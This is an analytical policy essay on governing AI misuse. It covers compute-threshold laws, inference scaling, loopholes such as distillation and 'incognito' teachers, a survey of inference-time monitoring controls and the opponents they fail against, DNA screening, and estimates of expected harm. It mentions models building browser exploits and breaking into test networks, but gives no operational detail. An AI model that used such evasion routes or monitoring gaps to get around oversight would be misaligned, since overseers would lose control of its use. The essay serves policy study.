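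### Kaplan's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders have usually overestimated the company's training compute.

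California and New York set their frontier-model thresholds at 10^26 training operations, so most of Anthropic's new models apparently don't count as frontier models under either law. The company is still covered if any of its models exceeds the threshold. Hardly any of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, so the training runs behind those harms may often have been too small to meet the state thresholds.

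The disclosure quickly started an argument on the forum LessWrong, where backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal would let researchers publish better algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the proposal's designers assumed, unmonitored clusters may also be large enough to use those algorithms. backslashN noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so Anthropic didn't get a low figure by leaving out those stages.

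Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that these are probably the Mythos and Fable models, the ones that matter for the worst misuse. Nesov guessed that training the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally good model would still take 10^26 today. The general point is sound even if those guesses are off, since the strongest models are the most likely to have used the most compute. But it may not hold for long, because at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed falls another threefold in about seven months.

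### The debate over thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the standard case for thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter because it tends to rise with capability, a developer knows it before training begins, and outsiders can check it at little cost. They say regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then set requirements based on tests and other evidence. The European rule, which a provider can contest, works roughly like this.

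In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues against compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep overtaking older large ones, and better data, fine-tuning and clever prompting improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Nobody has shown that risk jumps at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Hooker thinks that if governments use thresholds at all, they should adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

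Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect guide, but they disagree about which mistakes are acceptable in a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the closer look will clear it, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets a closer look. Events since 2024 support Hooker on this point. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched the best model of the previous August and was below both compute thresholds. But Heim and Koessler could answer that the newest abilities still seem to appear first in the largest developers' models, and that a threshold needs to catch those only once to warn a government.

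Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that most of these laws assumed developers would make better models by scaling up pretraining, the main training run on huge amounts of text, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall" and companies were turning to longer reasoning at inference. Pretraining has not hit a wall. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published curves showing that their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has continued to fall. But Caputo was right that pretraining is no longer the only important source of progress.

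David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that compute thresholds cover too much. An Anthropic-drafted bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size cost at least $10 million in early 2024. If hardware prices kept falling as they did up to 2021, it would cost about $2.5 million by 2028, which many startups could afford.

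Hooker and Sacks can both be right, because a fixed threshold catches more ordinary companies as compute gets cheaper and misses more capable models as algorithms improve. A regulator can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, since it would have to rise to keep covering only the frontier and fall to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the 10^26 threshold of October 2023 would by now have to be about 5 × 10^23 to cover the same level of ability. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that runs easily on a gaming card, was trained with more compute than that.

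Some developers are considering limits based on something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains from more efficient algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. That is a serious gap for preventing misuse, since Z.ai used reinforcement learning to improve GLM-5.3's hacking. The limits would also be voluntary, and a company that wanted to catch up would have little reason to accept them.

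The best defense of thresholds is the more modest claim by Pilz and colleagues that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". On this view, the rules let a government learn about a capability while only a few companies have it, so that others can prepare for its spread, which the rules aren't meant to prevent. Judging by the lags above, they have roughly four to six months before well-equipped attackers get an open-weight model with the capability, and perhaps a year before anyone with a gaming graphics card does.

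A training threshold obliges developers to test and report, but it doesn't by itself lengthen this period, which depends on whether developers keep their weights secure, how well they prevent distillation and when a rival publishes. The time is also more useful against some threats than others. The median company takes 43 days to fix a critical software flaw, so four months is long enough for nearly three rounds of repairs. Nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine for a new pathogen that quickly, so for biological weapons a few months' warning would mostly help governments decide whether the model's weights should ever become public.

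## Controls that act when a model is run, or on the harm itself

A training threshold doesn't restrict someone who runs a finished model, but other rules about computing power might, and so might measures unrelated to computing. A misuse falls outside training-compute controls if it needs no training run large enough to trigger them. It falls outside all compute controls only if nobody who supplies or oversees computing power could notice or stop it, and outside all control only if, in addition, nobody can block it, punish it or repair the harm.

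Misuse that escapes the training thresholds may still be controllable. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox escape them, but a company that rents out the chips for those attacks could check who its customers are. Someone who runs a phishing campaign on a gaming card at home avoids both controls, but a spam filter can still block the emails, and a bank can still stop the payment.

### Who can see a model running

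Large operations usually run in data centers that belong to someone else. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that rent out computing power should protect models from theft, record who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and can deny them boarding, and banks keep records to help prevent money laundering.

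A cloud provider can probably use billing records and basic hardware data to tell training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job used. It can't learn much more without access to the customer's code and data. The provider might therefore notice that a customer is running thousands of agents but not know whether they are repairing software or attacking it.

Heim and colleagues aimed their proposal at customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and few misuses cost nearly that much. GLM-5.2's full attempt on AISI's 20-machine network cost $46, so attempts on 100,000 such networks would cost $4.6 million. A lower limit would cover an operation of that size, but it would also cover many ordinary businesses. Identity checks could still help investigators after an attack, unless the attacker used a false identity or, like the ShinyHunters affiliates, a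 stolen key.

The developer of a closed model can see much more, because every request and answer passes through its servers. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, although approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. A cloud platform that offers another company's model may add its own checks. Google, for example, scans for suspected child abuse in images that its cloud customers send to Claude, separately from Anthropic's filters.

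Cloud providers and developers cannot see a model running on a private machine. Some networks split one model among computers in several places, so a fairly large job does not have to appear in any single data center.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Inference scaling improves a model's answers by using more compute to produce each one, for example by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling could make regulating models by their training compute ineffective.

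Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. If someone runs a model trained with 10^24 operations and spends 10,000 times the usual compute on a task, the equivalent training compute is

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations,

or nearly 10^27. The model is below every general threshold, but on that task it performs like one well above them all.

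The rule holds only while extra compute keeps helping. Ord points out that many methods reach a plateau, and that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Newer models can use more. OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time. But more compute doesn't guarantee success. GLM-5.3 failed to break Chrome with about 100 times the compute that each successful attack on Firefox took.

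Inference scaling helps most when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Among the misuses considered here, that makes it most useful for hacking, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. A fraudster can't test many versions of a message on the same victim, and a biological design has to be tested in a laboratory.

A home user can apply a lot of extra inference to one problem but not to many. At the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured for Qwen3-8B, one gaming card produces about 145 million tokens a day. If a task normally takes 10,000 tokens, the card could generate 10,000 times as many for it in about 17 hours. Generating 10,000 times the usual number of tokens for each of a million phishing emails would take more than 50 years.

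Ord also recognizes that if dangerous abilities come to depend on heavy inference, open-weight and stolen models become less dangerous, because whoever runs them has to pay for that inference. Inference scaling would then make training thresholds less effective and cloud providers' checks more useful. Like Caputo, Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to be stalling, but the argument about thresholds doesn't depend on that.

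Counting inference toward the threshold would be difficult because the rule would then depend on how each person used a model, whereas the present rules identify dangerous models. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and harder to apply.

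### Four ways to stay below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats inference as one of four ways a developer can get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold, and proposes a fix for each.

| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model that is below the threshold | General performance rises about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% of the original compute |
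| Use an existing model to help train a new one, for example by distillation | Up to 10 times less training compute | Cover every model whose teacher was above the threshold, or make the threshold 10 times lower |
| Expand a trained model by adding new weights and training further | 20% to 76% less training compute | Cut the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Use more inference per request | 100 to 1,000 times the inference replaces about 100 times the training | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

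In mathematics and coding, a model run with 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can match one trained with about 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute.

The fix for fine-tuning addressed President Biden's executive order, which has been revoked, and California and New York already count fine-tuning. The fix for model reuse would make a bigger difference. If Europe set a threshold of 10^24 operations for distilled models, a model with 32 billion weights would reach it after about 5 trillion training tokens, instead of the 52 trillion needed under the current threshold. DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 would all be above the lower threshold if their developers had used distillation.

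But a regulator would first have to find out about the distillation, and a company that copied a rival's model through fake accounts would be unlikely to report it. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a developer never releases and uses only to train smaller ones. To detect one, regulators would have to check what a company runs internally.

Pistillo and Villalobos's fix for inference has a further problem when the weights are public, because the developer doesn't know how much compute someone will later spend on an answer. They acknowledge that it would be hard to monitor the hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 operations. They also expect the cost of heavy inference to discourage some developers from using this loophole, but that cost would discourage an attacker with one valuable target much less.

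### Twenty controls on inference

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers twenty ways to govern a model while it runs. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying customers. Seven help verify what happened, and seven enforce limits, for example by filtering answers, restricting what agents may do or suspending accounts. Ansari rates each one's readiness on a four-step scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Number |
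|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Nobody has a working version in production | 1 |

A control can be "currently deployable" without giving a regulator reliable evidence of what a customer did. Token counting, which providers already do to bill customers, is one example. Ansari therefore also assesses how well each control works against different kinds of opponent. Of the 20 controls, 13 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a state-level one.

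None of these controls is adequate against a state that runs models on its own computers. Seventeen fail and three work partially. Fine-tuning defeats the controls that depend on a model's weights, and most of the others don't apply on a private computer.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person checked the readiness of only seven controls. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few controls checked, changing one rating would move the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. Nobody checked the ratings that matter most for misuse, which cover how well the controls withstand different opponents.

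The evidence for what providers offer came from keyword searches of four companies' documents, which can show that a feature exists but not that it works well. The main weakness is that a company can't filter requests that never reach its servers, and this is true however the features are scored.

### The privacy objection

Monitoring inference can mean reading what people ask, including questions about their health, legal troubles or politics. Ansari says a government rule requiring such monitoring would be more like communications surveillance than financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules.

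Errors strengthen the objection. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 innocent ones. If investigators read every flagged conversation, about 99% of the people whose conversations they read would have done nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem.

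Less intrusive monitoring also reveals less. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to use mainly information they already have about the type and size of a job. This protects customers' secrets but can't distinguish a scam from a customer-service program. Special hardware could prove which model produced an answer without revealing the question, but it wouldn't show whether the question was harmful. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this proof with its standard AI service.

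The objection is strongest against monitoring private computers, because a government would have to watch everyone who owns a suitable machine. It is weaker when a company checks its own service for abuse and customers know about it, though a government could still demand the logs. For misuse at home, measures that act on the harm are usually better because they don't require anyone to watch the model.

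### Adapting to models that people already have

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation. They aim to reduce the damage from a capability, given that people have it. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences when it does. In the paper's phishing example, a company avoids some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It defends itself by training staff, warning them about suspicious messages and requiring a colleague's approval for access to sensitive files. As a remedy, it could plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful.

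Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and don't claim that each one works. Training has limits. The German university in Czybik and colleagues' study warned its employees about the exercise, and about one in ten still clicked on the personalized emails. Requiring a second person's approval seems more promising for large payments, because the fraudster then has to fool two people.

Payment controls apply no matter how the fraudster produced the message. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, call the customer or refuse to pay a suspicious account. Romance scammers often want cryptocurrency, but many victims first have to move money out of a bank to buy it. These checks also inconvenience honest customers, and they do nothing about propaganda or fake nudes.

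Bernardi and colleagues suggest checking that social media users are human. This targets the supply of fake accounts, which is a bottleneck because someone with one gaming graphics card can generate far more posts than 1,000 fake accounts can publish unnoticed. But it wouldn't have stopped the Russian radio station in the Central African Republic, and checking everyone's identity would burden people who have good reasons to post anonymously.

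Networks need faster patching because GLM-5.3 built each Firefox attack within two days, while the median company takes about six weeks to fix a critical flaw. Faster patching protects against both criminals with open-weight models and foreign intelligence services. Bernardi and colleagues add remedies such as backup systems, rapid repair plans and compensation for victims, which matter most for hospitals and power grids that can't install every update at once.

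Bernardi and colleagues class criminal law as avoidance, even though punishment comes after the crime, because it works partly by deterrence. It works much better against harassment by a classmate or colleague, whom the victim can often identify, than against a scam compound abroad, so they also propose international agreements on justice. Neither measure does much to deter a foreign state's own hackers.

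### DNA synthesis screening

Some routes to a dangerous pathogen require made-to-order DNA, so companies that sell it can help prevent biological weapons by checking customers and comparing orders with known dangerous sequences. On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a policy that makes such screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

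The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover buyers without federal funding, which is a serious gap if the worry is a lone attacker or private group. Suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills in Congress could extend the rules to the whole market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other criticisms from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make misuse harder but warns that a buyer could evade screening by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall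 of Johns Hopkins notes that machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA.

The policy applies only in the United States, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that rules for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen too. Screening still needs to cover more suppliers and become more accurate. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

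AI could make dangerous sequences harder to recognize, because a design model might produce a sequence that works like a dangerous one without closely resembling it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can identify them. The mark would help only if the design tool added it, and someone running an open-weight tool could presumably leave it out.

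Screening can't be the only defense. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats screening as one part of a plan that also includes detecting outbreaks, tracing attackers and responding quickly.

### Which measures reach which threats

| Measure | Misuse it can reach | What gets past it |
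|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on people who rent chips | Intrusion with large open-weight models, big agent operations | Stolen accounts, private hardware, providers abroad |
| Filters, logs and bans on closed models | Any misuse of those models | Requests that look harmless, open-weight models |
| Payment checks | Phishing for money, romance scams, other fraud | Harm that involves no payment |
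| Limits on fake accounts | Influence operations, mass harassment | Established media, private messages |
| Faster patching and ordinary network security | Malware, intrusion | Flaws that defenders don't know about |
| DNA synthesis screening | Biological attacks that need synthetic DNA | Suppliers that don't screen, other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen |
| Criminal law | Offenders whom the police can identify and reach | Foreign states, anonymous offenders abroad |

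Harassment with fake sexual images is the hardest misuse to control, because someone who makes an image on a private computer needs no payment or fake account to do harm with it. A school or court can punish the person afterwards, and a website can remove copies, but people will still have seen the image. An intruder with the same computer still has to break into someone else's network, which its owner can secure beforehand.

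## What share of expected harm lies outside training-compute controls

Most acts of misuse involve no training run large enough for a threshold to cover. That doesn't tell us how much of the harm the thresholds miss, because a single successful biological attack could do more damage than decades of phishing. The quantity to estimate is

outside share = (expected harm that training-compute controls cannot reach) ÷ (all expected harm from AI misuse).

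Here, a control "reaches" a harm if it applies to something that must still happen before the harm can occur, such as training a better model. A control that reaches a harm may still fail to prevent it.

No one appears to have published an estimate of this share. Researchers have published most of what is needed to estimate it for cybercrime, but much less for catastrophes.

### The harm that AI adds

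Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the differences over all kinds of attack:

added harm = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N_0 × P_0 × h_0).

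The subtraction leaves only AI's uplift, since most fraud and hacking would happen anyway.

Their figures for phishing show how this works. Without AI, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at an average cost of $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. With AI, they assume 20% more attempts and a 12% success rate for the extra ones:

0.20 × 80,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

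This leaves the success rate of the original 80 million attempts unchanged. If those attackers also used AI and succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm would be $35.2 billion. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly adds new attempts or also makes existing ones more successful.

### What cybercrime already costs

These figures start from an estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates and builds its own from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, plus global spending on security. GovAI's summary, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, breaks the total into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in businesses' losses and response costs, and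 $100 billion in extra spending on defense. The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure.

In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with reported losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. The two figures are compatible because the FBI counts only losses that victims report to it and excludes what companies spend on defense. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound. The figure also covers internet crime in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss AI added.

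Some popular estimates are much higher. A forum post, *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, traces a figure of $8 trillion to an industry report that doesn't say who made the estimate. The post also raises a good objection to reasoning from such totals. If cybercrime cost over $1 trillion a year, anything that made attackers 1% more productive would add $10 billion in damage, and by that logic a government might have to ban ordinary software improvements.

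The objection still has some force at $500 billion, because a 0.2% increase adds $1 billion a year. The state laws also use $1 billion in their definition of catastrophic risk, but they apply it to a single incident.

### Two models of AI-enabled cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. Each model has four factors because it splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. For each attack, they first used threat reports and past cases to estimate the harm with little or no AI. They then estimated how the four factors would change as AI solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and the team used language models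 in the role of experts to produce estimates for more scenarios.

The AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The results are also becoming outdated, because leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, so it can no longer measure much improvement.

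Anterola and colleagues come closer to answering the question about controls. They estimate that a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service.

| Kind of attack | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion |
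| Attacks on hardened organizations, software suppliers, infrastructure and whole countries | $0.25 billion |

Existing models that anyone can run are good enough for most of the harm in the first row, while the second row depends on a model that can take over a company network by itself. If only the first row lies outside training-compute controls, then 73% of the expected harm from cybercrime does (49.65 ÷ 67.9).

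That percentage depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for each kind of attack so that the total without AI would come to $500 billion, and they call the dominance of low-skill crime "a modelling choice". They also have two conflicting estimates of how often an AI-assisted break-in at a large company succeeds. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's 32-step network give 60%, while multiplying the chances of success at each step gives 8.4%. With the lower figure, the second row shrinks to about $2.5 billion and the share of expected harm outside training-compute controls rises to 95%.

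Better defenses would lower the share of expected harm that lies outside training-compute controls. The $67.9 billion total doesn't account for AI's help to defenders, which Anterola and colleagues think is most advanced against phishing and common malware. If AI let defenders prevent three-quarters of the harm in the first row, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and that share to 40%.

The last row assumes that AI-assisted attacks on the hardest targets nearly always fail. This assumption looks outdated now that GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's hardened network. But the model includes so few of these attacks that even if they succeeded as often as ordinary ones, the row would grow only to $3.6 billion, and about 70% of expected harm would still lie outside training-compute controls.

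### How release changes the harm

Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on who can use the model.

| Access to the model | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 |
| Public service | 1 |
| Public service with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Approved customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 |

The ranges reflect differences in attackers' skill. Checking customers' identities keeps out nearly all small-time criminals, but an intelligence service can pose as a legitimate company.

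With these multipliers, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion a year in expected harm with open weights and $0.32 billion if only approved customers could use it. The first figure is more than 400 times the second, although the training compute is the same. The multipliers are guesses that Anterola and colleagues say need independent audits, and the true ratio could be much smaller. Still, a rule that counts training operations but then lets the developer publish the weights would leave most of this harm in place, while a rule that used the count to decide which models need access limits could prevent much of it.

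To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public service allows, which no open-weight release could do.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological weapons. In cybercrime, a forecaster can compare estimates of N, P and h with breach reports and tests on simulated networks. In biology, there have been effectively no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often such a project succeeds or how many people it would kill. Experts can still estimate the chance of success at each stage, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against. The existing evidence, including the uplift trials, covers only parts of the process.

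Multiplying the stages together also requires a decision about alternatives. One very difficult stage keeps the overall chance low, but if an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance, the chance of completing it is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

A risk model that includes only one route to an attack will make the attack look harder than it is. Anterola and colleagues say experts still disagree about how many stages of an attack have real alternatives.

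Forecasters have more evidence about large cyberattacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop "elite exploits", the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. An elite exploit must work on widely used software without the victim doing anything. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox don't qualify, because the victim has to open a web page.

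According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the American power grid, which GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarizes, a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The size of this gap suggests that such an attack is unlikely, but it isn't enough to estimate the probability.

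Other experts give their forecasts in words rather than numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates how conflicts that don't involve great powers would affect each part of the formula for expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and concludes that they are "likely or probable" to increase that harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant called dangerous capabilities a low-probability but high-impact risk, while another said they were already doing severe harm. Such forecasts help to rank risks, but nobody can put them into a formula.

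*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past events. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta, given the street corner, time and wind speed. In August 2026, Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* urged the federal government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

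Insurers would still be guessing, and a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem more plausible than it is. But they would have to state their guesses as numbers, which others could dispute.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose everyday misuse, which needs only a model people can already run, adds $50 billion in harm a year, close to Anterola and colleagues' figure of $49.9 billion for a model that can't complete a whole network attack. Suppose also that a possible catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world's yearly economic output. The table gives the share of expected harm that lies outside training-compute controls for three yearly probabilities of the catastrophe.

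| Yearly probability | Expected harm from the catastrophe | Controls reach all of it | Controls reach half of it | An already released model is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 billion | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 5% | 52% | 100% |

For example, at an annual probability of 0.1%, the catastrophe adds $100 billion a year in expected harm, so if controls reach all of it, the share outside them is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. The two kinds of harm are equal at a probability of 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000 each year. Below that probability, most expected harm lies outside the controls even if they reach all of the harm from the catastrophe.

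The outside share also depends on the amount of everyday harm, but less than on the probability of catastrophe. If everyday harm scales with the estimate of total cybercrime, the 90% interval for that estimate implies a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. At a catastrophe probability of 0.1%, the outside share in the favorable case would then range from 9% to 50%. Raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% lowers the share from 83% to 5%.

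Only an extreme catastrophe would substantially lower the share of expected harm that lies outside training controls. An attack that just met the $1 billion threshold in the laws' definition of catastrophic risk would be 100,000 times smaller than the one in the example. Even if such an attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, it would add only $0.1 billion to expected annual harm, and the outside share would stay above 99%. The case for training controls as a way to reduce expected harm therefore rests mainly on disasters far above that threshold.

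Counting harm in dollars also leaves out much of the harm described in earlier sections. Fake sexual images and false news have no agreed dollar value, and both need only inference or a model that someone else has adapted. If people valued that harm at another $50 billion a year, the share of expected harm outside training-compute controls would rise from 33% to 50% at a probability of 0.1%.

### The same example by the act and by the source

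Classifying harm by what the wrongdoer does puts practically 100% of expected harm outside training-compute controls, whatever the probability of catastrophe, because hardly any wrongdoer trains a model with enough compute to reach the thresholds. This method is useful for deciding whom to watch at the moment of an attack, but it would produce the same share even if a rule on training could have prevented the catastrophe.

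Counting harm by its source requires knowing which training runs made it possible and whether the controls covered those runs. The 40% in the next table is also an invented number.

| Where the harms come from | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a covered run, everyday harm from smaller runs | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Catastrophe and 40% of everyday harm from covered runs | 50% | 20% | 3% |
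| Catastrophe from a run below the threshold, 40% of everyday harm from covered runs | 67% | 87% | 98% |

In the last row, a more probable catastrophe raises the outside share, because the controls don't cover the catastrophe either. The choice between the second and third rows depends on how much compute it takes to train the dangerous model and on which law we consider, since a run of 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Kaplan's disclosure about the training compute of recent Claude models makes the third row seem more plausible.

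The second row overstates how much harm the controls could prevent, because many of the training runs behind everyday harm are already finished and a control adopted today can't affect them.

### How a first terrorist attack with AI might happen

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published Casper, Kamachee and colleagues' *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what caused it. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

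Stephen Casper, the lead author, predicted in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major attack would probably involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. The definition of a major attack is similar to the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

The prediction leaves out closed models with good safeguards and terrorists who train a large model themselves. In both of the cases it covers, the attackers use a model that somebody else trained.

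Training-compute controls are most likely to reach closed frontier models. The training run for such a model may well exceed a compute threshold, and the developer would then have pre-release duties, which could include improving the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the controls can help only if the model has not yet been trained and its training run will be large enough to be covered.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that controls would reach the closed model every time and the open-weight model half the time. A quarter of the catastrophe's expected harm would then lie outside the controls. In the example above, with a yearly probability of 0.1%, the outside share would be

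(50 + 0.25 × 100) ÷ 150 = 50%.

This stretches the prediction, since an attack that barely counts as major and one that costs $100 trillion may involve different kinds of models. The larger attack might well need abilities that only the strongest closed models have.

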